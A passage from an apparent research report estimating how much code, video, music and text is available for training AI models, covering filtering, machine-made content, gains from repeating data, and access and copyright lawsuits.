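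Public repositories hold only part of the world's code. The blog Educating Silicon cites estimates that people have written 1 to 3 trillion lines in total, which is 10 to 30 trillion tokens at about 10 tokens per line. Most of this code is private and, according to the blog, a substantial amount has probably been lost.

Both inputs are weak. The line totals are other people's estimates, and the figure of 10 tokens per line is a quick guess for lines that range from a single bracket to a long formula. The blog called the result plausible because it was about 20 times the 0.8 trillion tokens of public code then available. But no measurement shows what that ratio should be, and the ratio falls to between 2 and 6 with the newer public total of 4.9 trillion tokens.

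GitHub's split between public and private work gives another rough check. FAUN.dev's *AI takes over GitHub* reports that 81.5% of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories, or 4.4 for every public one. If private code were also 4.4 times as large as public code, it would come to 3.4 trillion tokens based on The Stack v2 and about 22 trillion based on the newer version. Only the second figure fits the blog's estimate. However, contributions are a poor measure of tokens, and this method leaves out code that companies keep on their own servers.

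The figure of 30 trillion tokens can be an upper bound only if each piece of code is counted once. The newest raw collection contains about 35 trillion tokens of public files, at 3.2 bytes per token, including near-copies and machine-generated data.

The bound may also go out of date quickly. If each of the 34.3 billion commits of 2026 added ten lines (an illustrative figure), together they would add 343 billion lines, or 11 to 34% of the estimated total for all earlier years. Many of these lines would be copies or replacements.

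Researchers can't easily improve the estimate by sampling, because they can't see most private code. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial code, notes that the existing datasets it reviewed draw only on public repositories. If private code differs from public code in its languages, quality or amount of copying, those datasets wouldn't show it.

### Reviews, notebooks and questions

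Developers look in the material around the code to learn what its author tried first, why a reviewer objected or how someone found a bug, because the finished program doesn't show these things. Lozhkov and colleagues collected several kinds of this material for StarCoder2, the family of coding models they trained on The Stack v2.

| Material | Billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Jupyter notebooks, in two formats | 31.0 |
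| Pull requests | 19.5 |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | 11.1 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 10.3 |
| Kaggle notebooks | 1.7 |
| Documentation | 1.6 |
| Total | 75.2 |

The total is about a tenth of the 775 billion tokens of code. It includes many Jupyter notebooks twice, once as plain programs and once with their explanations and results, so the amount of distinct material is smaller.

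The total for pull requests depends heavily on which ones are kept. The researchers found about 300 million but used only 3.3 million. They removed any that bots had opened, that nobody had approved or merged, or that had very short descriptions. They also took a smaller share from busy projects to increase variety. The remaining pull requests average about 5,900 tokens each. At that length, all 300 million would total roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, but much of that would be surrounding code that also appears in the main dataset.

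Full change histories could be larger still. BigCode used only the latest version of each project, apart from the changes in pull requests. Software Heritage's *A new era of software engineering, cybersecurity, & AI* counts more than 5 billion unique commits. If each commit's message and changed lines averaged 200 tokens, the histories would contain about 1 trillion tokens. Nobody appears to have measured the average, and many commits only update a version number.

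Hugging Face's newest version includes Jupyter notebooks but not issues, pull requests or documentation. Other projects supply some of the missing material. *OctoLong* (2026), for example, uses about 2.3 million samples of GitHub issues and pull-request discussions from a collection called Common Pile.

New public programming questions and answers have almost disappeared. Stack Overflow, the main site for them, received 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. In December 2025 it received 3,862, 78% fewer than a year earlier, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. In July 2026 it received 1,442, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

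Stack Overflow's decline began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, so AI assistants can't be the whole explanation. They probably explain much of the recent fall, since a programmer can now ask an assistant without leaving the code editor. Those conversations also contain questions and answers, but they are private.

At first, the site lost mainly familiar questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. The whole site now receives fewer than 1,672 questions a month.

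The lost volume is small. The Stack Overflow data for StarCoder2 averages about 900 tokens per question, including its answers. At that length, a year of questions at the July 2026 rate would add about 16 million tokens, or 0.15% of the 10 billion already collected. The more serious loss is independent answers about new software, with votes showing which ones readers found useful, because repeating old questions can't replace them.

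### Common and rare languages

Public code is concentrated in a few programming languages. After removing near-copies, Lozhkov and colleagues had 548 gigabytes of Java but 6.1 of Julia, a language for scientific computing. Filtering left 480 gigabytes of Java and 1.8 of Julia, a ratio of about 260 to 1. Capping Java at 200 gigabytes reduced the ratio to 109 to 1 in the training set.

At 3.2 bytes per token, the filtered Julia code is about 0.6 billion tokens, and the Java code, before the limit is applied, is about 150 billion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the Julia code would be enough to train a model with about 30 million parameters, and the Java code would be enough for one with 7.5 billion.

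A model can use what it learns from common languages when it works in rare ones. StarCoder2-15B, the largest model in its family, matched or beat a model more than twice its size on several rare languages, including Julia. To help with such languages, the team had also paired about 4 million programs with their versions in LLVM, an intermediate form to which many languages can be converted. The results don't show how much of the model's success came from this pairing.

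Recent growth probably makes the imbalance worse. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese article on GitHub's latest report, reports that TypeScript is the main language in 35% of new repositories with signs of AI agents and 24% of those without. TypeScript already had the most contributors of any language.

### How a model can train on 4 trillion tokens

A developer may report training on several trillion tokens of code, which seemed impossible when the largest open training set had 775 billion. StarCoder2-15B shows how repetition can produce such a figure. Its training set had 913 billion unique tokens, including the 775 billion of code, the material in the table above, and some mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The model went through this set 4.49 times:

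913 billion × 4.49 ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

If the team repeated every part of the dataset equally, about 3.5 trillion of the training tokens were code. The paper says that training never exceeded five passes over the data, but it reports 5.31 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Looser filters can have an even larger effect. At 3.2 bytes per token, BigCode's full 67.5 terabytes equal about 21 trillion tokens, and the 32.1 terabytes left after it removed near-copies equal about 10 trillion. A developer who keeps more of these files can report a much larger dataset without finding new sources. A developer who saved older snapshots may also have projects that have since gone offline and earlier versions of projects that are still public.

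Generated code can raise the total further. *OctoLong* lists about 1.9 million samples from CraneCode, a collection of synthetic programs that was also used to train Olmo 3, an open language model.

With the newest release of the Stack, a developer can get several trillion distinct tokens from public GitHub code alone. A reported total of 4 trillion tokens could therefore mean one pass through a broad collection or several passes through a much smaller one. To compare that total with the supply of code, a forecaster needs to know how many of the tokens were unique and what share models generated.

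## Subtracting low-quality, duplicate and machine-made data, and allowing for repetition

The raw stocks of images, video, audio and code include blurred photographs, re-uploaded clips and songs composed by software. To estimate how much useful training data they contain, a forecaster multiplies each raw stock by three factors:

effective stock = raw stock × share kept after filtering × share not machine-made × gain from repetition

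The two shares reduce the stock, and the gain from repetition increases it. This version of the formula still includes data that developers can't reach or lawfully use, which has to be subtracted separately.

For text, the loss from filtering and the gain from repetition nearly cancel. If developers keep 20% of web text, within the 10 to 40% that Villalobos and colleagues assume, a fivefold gain from repetition leaves the total unchanged. Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is 59% of the text on the indexed web. The near-match is a coincidence, since a two- to fivefold gain could leave anywhere from 0.2 to 2 times the original amount, depending on how much text developers keep.

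### Subtracting the same data twice

The factors overlap, so multiplying them can give the wrong total. Suppose 40 of 100 video clips are blurred or static, 20 are machine-made, and 15 of these are both. Multiplying 60% by 80% gives 48 remaining clips, but 55 actually remain. A forecaster can avoid this error by measuring the machine-made share only among the clips that survive the quality filter. Here that share is 5 of 60, so about 92% of the filtered clips are kept, and 60% × 92% gives about 55%.

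Some raw counts already exclude part of what the formula subtracts. Software Heritage counts identical code files only once, but counts of online video include every re-upload. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web excludes AI-generated text, so its machine-made factor is 1.

Their 10 to 40% range has a similar problem. They describe it as a share of deduplicated text, but the 10% comes from an experiment in which deduplication cut Common Crawl to 20% of its original size and filtering then discarded half of what remained. The final dataset was 10% of the raw text but 50% of the deduplicated text. In the other experiment they cite, filtering removed only about 30%. A forecaster who starts from raw web pages should therefore use a share near 10% and not subtract duplicates again. With a two- to fivefold gain from repetition, that would give 100 to 255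 trillion tokens, less than the published 300 trillion.

Individual filters overlap too. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a report on a model that generates interactive video scenes, describes a pipeline that keeps only clips that pass every test. If five tests each pass 80% of clips, 33% remain when the failures are unrelated, but 80% remain when the same clips fail every test. A reliable estimate therefore needs the measured share of clips that pass all the tests, because the individual pass rates are not enough to calculate it.

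### What the filters remove

Video developers usually start by cutting footage into single shots, because a hidden cut would make the scene seem to change abruptly. *AlayaWorld* then rejects clips that are badly exposed, motionless or shaky, or that have more than 10% black border. *VidaForge* (2026), which presents open tools for preparing training video, adds a filter for visible text, which presumably catches subtitles and many watermarks. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes cropping clips and discarding any that lose more than 40% of the frame.

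*VidaForge* also illustrates two ways to remove repeated material. The first gives each frame a short code, so that similar frames get similar codes. In one example, the codes matched across every frame of four clips, each from a different video, and the pipeline kept one clip. The second uses a neural network to group clips by content. From one group of six clips, all from different videos, the pipeline kept two, although all six had passed the quality filters and the first test for copies. This stricter method can discard original footage only because it resembles other footage.

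Developers also filter according to what they are building. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which describes a later version of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, reports that the team excluded video games and cartoons because the models are meant to predict the physical world. A developer of an animation generator would want the cartoons. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes the newest version, reports that the team rejects split-screen, rotated and static videos but only flags clips with motion blur or text overlays, keeping them for the main stage of training.

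Captioned pictures need another check, because the text beside a web image often describes something else. A developer can use a model to score how well each caption matches its picture and drop the worst pairs, or keep the picture and have a model write a new caption. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* takes the second approach with video, describing each clip as a standard step before removing near-copies.

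### How much survives

Published pipelines keep between 3% and 61% of their data. The shares below are calculated from the sizes developers report. The speech and code rows use the collections described in earlier sections.

| Pipeline | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, *Cosmos 3* | 7.8 billion | 767 million | 10% |
| Images, *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* | over 10 billion | 5 billion | up to 50% |
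| Video, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | over 6 billion clips | 200 million clips | about 3% |
| Video, *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* | over 10 million hours | 0.4–2.2 million hours | 4–22% |
| Speech, Granary | 1.06 million hours | 643,000 hours | 61% |
| Code, The Stack v2 | 67.5 TB | about 2.5 TB | 4% |
| Code, The Stack v3 | 113.7 TB | 15.9 TB | 14% |

The HunyuanVideo range is wide because the team reports about 800 million clips of 2 to 10 seconds but not their average length. *Cosmos 3* reports 347.7 million clips from 3 billion source videos. These counts can't be converted into a share of hours, but they show that at most 12% of the source videos supplied any clips.

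The rows aren't strictly comparable. The HunyuanVideo team counted its 10 million hours after removing duplicates and corrupted files, and NVIDIA made its count after dropping clips shorter than five seconds, so both kept a smaller share of their original downloads than the table shows. Those downloads were probably better than average, since developers choose what to collect.

Developers with plenty of data can use strict filters, and they could relax them in a shortage. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the trade-off between filtering text and repeating it. From about 178 billion tokens, they kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it almost twice, for a total of 84 billion tokens. This filtering improved results on language tests. They also tried removing every document that shared a 100-character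 passage with another. This left 21 billion tokens, and training on them four times brought no improvement. They recommend filtering mainly when the data is noisy, although their tests didn't measure other benefits of removing copies, such as less memorization.

### How much new content is machine-made

Music has the best measurements. Deezer, a French streaming service, has used its own detector for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025, when such tracks made up 10% of daily uploads. The later figures come from Tweakers (*Deezer*), Simpson (*Daily deliveries keep increasing*), CelebrityAccess (*Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry*, 2026) and Music Business Worldwide (*Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*). The last column is calculated from the other two.

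| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 18,000–20,000 | 18% | 82,000–91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of other tracks hardly changed. AI music has therefore increased the total supply without visibly reducing the supply of human music, and the main burden for developers is telling the two apart. The latest share of AI music also doesn't apply to the whole stock, because most older recordings predate music generators.

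Deezer's totals don't quite match its daily figures. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports over 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. The company had counted 13.4 million for 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the next eight months, or 118,000 a day. That is well above the highest reported daily rate, possibly because Deezer also scanned older uploads.

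These AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. A developer who collects popular songs would therefore get far fewer AI tracks than one who samples new uploads. Even so, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell which were which.

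Deezer's counts leave out songs made only partly with AI, and its detector may miss music from unfamiliar generators. Deezer also said in July 2026 that it would remove AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, so the AI share of its catalogue could fall while the AI share of uploads rises.

There seems to be no comparable series for images, video or public code. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says its Claude models write over 80% of the code it merges. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much of the code in public repositories is machine-made.

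For text, Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 46 trillion tokens a year, equal to 9 to 25% of all the text users uploaded in 2024. But much of this output stays in private conversations.

### When machine-made data does harm

Machine-made data does the most harm when each new model trains mainly on the output of the last. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a rare bird. If a model reproduces this frequency perfectly and generates 10,000 pictures, there is still a 37% chance that none of them shows the bird. If that happens and the next model trains only on those pictures, it can't learn what the bird looks like, and neither can later models trained the same way. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated rounds of such training made the output increasingly uniform and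 unrealistic.

Other studies in the review found that machine-made data brought diminishing or even negative returns. Mixing in human data or using more varied examples somewhat reduced these problems. Human data helps because it puts rare cases back in each round of training. Developers still have the data people created before generators became common, so they don't have to rely on new uploads alone for human data.

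Machine-made data works best where a computer can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. Machine-made code in public repositories may therefore be less of a problem than machine-made pictures, if someone tests the code.

The 2024 review doesn't establish what share of machine-made data is safe. Because of this uncertainty, the formula gives such data no value, which undervalues machine-made code that passes its tests. The formula can also overestimate how much data is left, because developers can't subtract machine-made data they can't detect.

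A real recording with an automatic transcript should stay in the stock because the voice is a person's, even though the transcript may contain errors. The same is true of photographs with generated captions.

### How often a model can reuse its data

Muennighoff and colleagues' study is also the main source on how much repeating data helps. They trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of distinct text and the number of epochs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens. Its error was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

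They summarized the results in a formula for the effective dataset size D′:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R\* is a constant they estimated at about 15. Each repeat adds less than the one before. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, eight are worth 6.6 times, and the total never exceeds 16 times, however many epochs are run.

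Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from this work, then lowered the upper end to 5 times because the largest gains would require an impractical number of epochs. A fivefold gain takes between five and six epochs, according to the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the gain more directly by comparing models trained on repeated data with models of the same size trained once on different amounts of fresh data. In the second epoch, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. When training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five epochs, and the dataset was then worth 2.5 to 3 times its size in fresh data. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs, and the dataset was worth about 5.5 times its size. A twofold to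 fivefold gain is therefore reasonable, at least for models of the size they tested.

Larger models benefit less from repetition if the amount of unique data stays the same. When Chai and Xiong fixed the number of unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer who responds to a data shortage by enlarging the model would therefore gain less from repeating the data.

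The older formula can't show this damage, since it assumes that an extra epoch never makes a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty to the predicted error. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. More repeats, a larger model or less unique data all increase it. In more detailed versions, each additional epoch does more harm than the last.

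They tested both formulas by training models on 500 million unique tokens with the same computing power. The optimum was 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the 2023 formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under theirs. Their model had a *perplexity* (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other. They also found that strong *weight decay*, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

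*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for a simple statistical model that the maximum gain from repeating data rises with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and its language-model experiments suggest a similar trend. The effect of repetition can also depend on the stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in a late stage where a model learns from long worked solutions, repeating a small set can beat a single pass through a larger one.

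Chai and Xiong found that models did worse when trained several times on one part of the dataset before moving on to the next. Predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated. Code is often more predictable than prose, so it may tolerate fewer repeats.

### Whether diffusion models can repeat far more

A *masked diffusion* model learns by filling in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, instead of predicting the next token. The program hides different tokens each time it repeats a sentence, so one sentence provides many different training examples.

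*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 next-token models with 100 diffusion models, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. Repeated data was nearly as good as fresh data for about 4 epochs in next-token models and about 100 epochs in diffusion models. The paper estimated R\* at about 31 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models.

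Diffusion models need much more computation to benefit from repeated data. With 100 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and reached an error of 3.55, while the best next-token model trained for 50 epochs and reached 3.71. The researchers estimated how much computation diffusion needs to overtake next-token training for a given amount of unique data. For the 0.6 billion tokens of filtered Julia code in The Stack v2, their formula gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what was used to train Grok 4. For 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's dataset, it gives about 8×10³⁰ FLOP, or 17,000 times Grok 4's training run.

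The second result extends the formula far beyond the tested range, and another experiment suggests that the result may be much too high. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. It overtook a matched next-token model within a budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 epochs. That took roughly 1.5×10²² FLOP, about a seventieth of what the formula gives. Part of the gap may be because the formula lets each type of model use its best size. Even if the formula is 70 times too high for Llama 3's dataset, diffusion would need about 250 times Grok 4's computation to overtake next-token training there. The method therefore looks more useful for scarce kinds of data than for the web as a whole.

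Diffusion itself may not be the cause of the advantage. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and compared their average scores on six language tests.

| Training method | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token | 46.8 |
| Next-token, with tokens hidden at random | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
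| Next-token, stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token, with dropout | 51.3 |

*Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize examples. Randomly hiding tokens gave a next-token model almost all of the diffusion model's advantage, and dropout or stronger weight decay more than matched that advantage.

The other two teams disagree. Ni and colleagues found that added noise helped next-token models but couldn't close the gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from hiding tokens or from dropout in the layers that relate words to one another. Gao and colleagues got their best result from dropout in a different part of the network, which may explain some of the conflict. Gao and colleagues' experiment and the weight-decay result from Lovelace and colleagues both suggest that next-token models can gain more from repetition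 than they do under the usual training settings. None of these experiments used images, video or sound, so applying their numbers to those kinds of data is a guess.

### From raw to effective video

The table applies the formula to the earlier count of 14 to 30 trillion seconds of public video. It uses the video shares from the two pipelines above and the text figure for the gain from repetition. The factor for machine-made video is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it.

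| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stock, trillion seconds | 14 | 30 |
| Share kept after filtering | 3% | 22% |
| Share not machine-made | 80% | 100% |
| Gain from repetition | 2 | 5 |
| Effective stock, trillion seconds | 0.7 | 33 |

The high value is about 50 times the low one. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, a range of about 1.5 to 15 trillion seconds is more reasonable, with a midpoint of 4.7 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of the text, images, video and audio available by 2030 also spans a factor of 50, from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Its range also allows for uncertainty about access and token conversion.

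Most of the uncertainty in the video estimate comes from the share of data kept after filtering. Running one published filtering pipeline on a random sample of YouTube videos would therefore improve the estimate more than counting the videos more accurately.

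## Which data a developer can reach and may lawfully use

The estimate of 1.5 to 15 trillion seconds of effective video assumes that a developer can use any public clip that passes its filters. In practice, the usable amount depends on who the developer is. Google already stores everything on YouTube, while an outside laboratory has to download the videos against the site's terms, buy licences or do without. The usable amount also depends on lawsuits, most of which are undecided.

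### Who holds the data

People who upload videos to YouTube keep the copyright, but they give Google a licence to reproduce, modify and use the videos in connection with its business. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) says the licence may cover training AI models. YouTube's terms also forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos that the uploader has released under a permissive licence. YODAS v3 consists of such videos, so it conflicts with YouTube's terms despite the uploaders' permission. In December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets uploaders allow outside companies to train on their videos, but it is off by default.

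Meta has a similar advantage with Instagram, and ByteDance with TikTok. Meta says it trains on adults' public posts, and in 2025 it gave users in the EU a form to object to this. An objection stops Meta from training on the user's posts but doesn't make them available to anyone else.

Images are less concentrated. The pictures in public collections such as CommonPool come from a great many websites, so no single company can cut off access to them. Google Photos also holds a huge number of pictures, but storing a customer's private photograph doesn't by itself give Google the right to train on it.

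In music, the companies that hold the files often don't own the rights. YouTube and the streaming services have the recordings, but a developer who wants permission needs it from record companies and music publishers.

Microsoft owns GitHub, the world's largest host of open-source software, but this gives it little advantage in public code because anyone can copy a public repository. Private repositories, which received about four-fifths of contributions in 2025, could give it an advantage, but hosting them doesn't automatically give Microsoft permission to train on them. Open-source licences let others reuse public code on certain conditions. One of the most common is that every copy must include the author's name and the licence, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026).

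### How much public datasets depend on YouTube

Longpre, Singh and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 to their original sources. These included 95 speech datasets totaling 775,000 hours and 104 video datasets totaling 1.13 million hours. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech (about 535,000 hours) and 71% of the video (about 800,000 hours). The paper also includes a figure of nearly a million hours from YouTube for each, which can't be right for speech because the speech datasets total only 775,000 hours.

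The 800,000 hours of video are about 0.03% of what YouTube held in 2024, so public datasets contain almost none of the site's video even though they depend heavily on it.

The audit also compared the licence on each dataset with the terms of the sites and models that its contents came from.

| Share of tokens or hours | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own licence forbids commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
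| At least one source restricts commercial use | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| A source restricts commercial use but the dataset's licence doesn't | 79% | 55% | 65% |

A company would rule out a third of the video if it checked only the licences on the datasets, and 99% if it also respected the terms of the original sources.

The text figure applies only to datasets for the later stages of training, not to web text in general. Many of the restrictions on these datasets come from companies such as OpenAI, which forbid customers to use model output to build competing models. The audit did not cover images. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether all these terms are enforceable, so the table shows what owners have asked for, which may be more than a court would enforce.

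### Websites that turn crawlers away

An earlier audit by the same group, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined the websites behind three large text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The group combined the largest web domains in each dataset, 3,950 in all, with 10,000 chosen at random, and used archived copies to see how each site's rules had changed between January 2016 and April 2024.

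Many sites use a file called *robots.txt* to list the pages that named crawlers should not visit. The file has no legal force of its own, although the major search engines obey it. A site's terms of service are a contract and may be enforceable, but most crawlers ignore them.

| Share of text tokens on restricted sites | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by robots.txt, all sites | about 1% | 5–7% |
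| Blocked by robots.txt, largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| Restricted by terms of service, all sites | – | 45–55% |

The robots.txt rows count a site as restricted if it fully blocks any of several AI companies or web archives, so they overstate the loss for most developers. The largest sites in C4 closed 25.9% of their tokens to OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% to Anthropic's, 9.8% to Google's AI crawler and 4.1% to Meta's. They closed only 1% to Google's search crawler, presumably because they want to appear in search results.

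These restrictions probably affect video and audio more than text. Of the 2,000 largest sites, 59% had video and 42% had standalone audio, compared with 19% and 3% of the random sample. The largest sites were also about eight times as likely to have a restrictive robots.txt file. But the audit weighted sites by their text, so it can't show how many images or hours of audio a crawler would lose by obeying the restrictions.

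Longpre and colleagues predicted that websites would use robots.txt to close off another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7 to 11% on the largest sites. The best later measurement for images is Oh and colleagues' test of DataComp links, in which websites had refused about 6% of download requests by April 2026. This test counted refusals, whereas Longpre and colleagues' audit counted posted rules. A site that posts a rule may still deliver the image to a crawler that ignores it.

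### Images: a ruling in London and claims in California

In the US, developers who copy work without permission usually argue that the copying is *fair use*, a legal rule that permits some copying. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. None of the US cases described here has produced a ruling on whether training is fair use.

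Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures. Stability admitted copying them but said none of the copying took place in the UK. Getty couldn't prove otherwise and dropped the claim, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's other main argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that Getty won only a narrow point about its watermarks appearing in generated pictures, and that the judge let it appeal on whether the model is a copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

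The London ruling suggests that a developer who trains abroad can avoid liability in the UK, but it doesn't make it lawful to train on Getty's pictures. Getty has a separate suit in the US, where most of the training took place.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, another image generator, in California. Moon (2026) reported in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that Midjourney claims fair use and wants the studios to disclose how they use AI themselves. In September 2026 a judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The case was still pending in late November. Clough (2026) reported in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement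 Suit* that the judge was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe.

### Video: why fair use may not decide the YouTube cases

A determined developer can download huge numbers of YouTube videos. Willison (2024) summarizes leaked messages from NVIDIA employees who collected footage for the Cosmos models using yt-dlp, a free downloading program, and kept changing their internet addresses. The news report he links to puts the rate at "a human lifetime" of video per day. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 700,000 hours a day, and the 20 million hours of raw Cosmos footage would have taken about a month to download.

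YouTubers have now sued at least eight companies over such downloads. Their most successful claim so far concerns the downloading itself rather than training. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. YouTube encrypts part of each video stream's address and keeps changing it, and the YouTubers say that download software breaks the law by getting around this.

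| Defendant | Judge refused to dismiss the suit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | August 2026 | MediaPost |
| ByteDance | October 2026 | Atkins |
| Apple | October 2026 | TechCentral.ie |
| Runway | by early November 2026 | Law360 |

Judges have refused to dismiss suits against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), ByteDance (Atkins, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, 2026), Apple (TechCentral.ie, *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*) and Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). A refusal to dismiss means only that the alleged conduct would break the law if the allegations were true. Suits against Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon are also pending.

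Apple argued that it can't have bypassed an access control, because anyone can watch the videos. The judge disagreed, saying that YouTube restricts access to its platform and its streaming technology. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, criticizes an earlier decision that used similar reasoning. He points out that the law can punish someone for bypassing a restriction even if their later use of the work is fair use. US appeals courts disagree about whether this should be possible. McCarthy also warns that almost every modern website uses encrypted addresses, access tokens or limits on automated requests. If these all count as access controls, the same argument could apply to images and sound elsewhere on the web.

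Damages can reach $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, so a million downloads could cost up to $2.5 billion.

ByteDance, Meta and Snap all have their own video platforms. If the claims against them are true, even a company with trillions of seconds of its own footage may also want YouTube's.

### Music: from lawsuits to licences

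The three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio, two companies that make AI music generators, in June 2024. Some of these disputes have ended in settlements that include licences.

| | Universal | Warner | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | settled, October 2025 | settled, November 2025 | still suing |
| Suno | still suing | settled, November 2025 | still suing |

Udio has also signed deals with the publisher Kobalt, a US publishers' association and Merlin, which represents independent labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. After a judge limited Sony's case to 333 recordings, Sony filed a second suit over thousands more, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

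Suno has admitted training on "tens of millions" of recordings. If that means at least 20 million, it equals at least a fifth of Spotify's catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that the labels used audio-recognition software to identify 61,026 of their recordings in Suno's training data, which they called a small fraction of the matches. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, these recordings would cost Suno about $9.2 billion in damages.

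Universal and Sony have since filed a second suit against Suno over 60,202 recordings. In its answer, Suno again admitted downloading music from YouTube with yt-dlp and pleaded fair use (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until a judge rules on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). In August, another judge let independent artists pursue a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protections (Moreno, *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims*, 2026).

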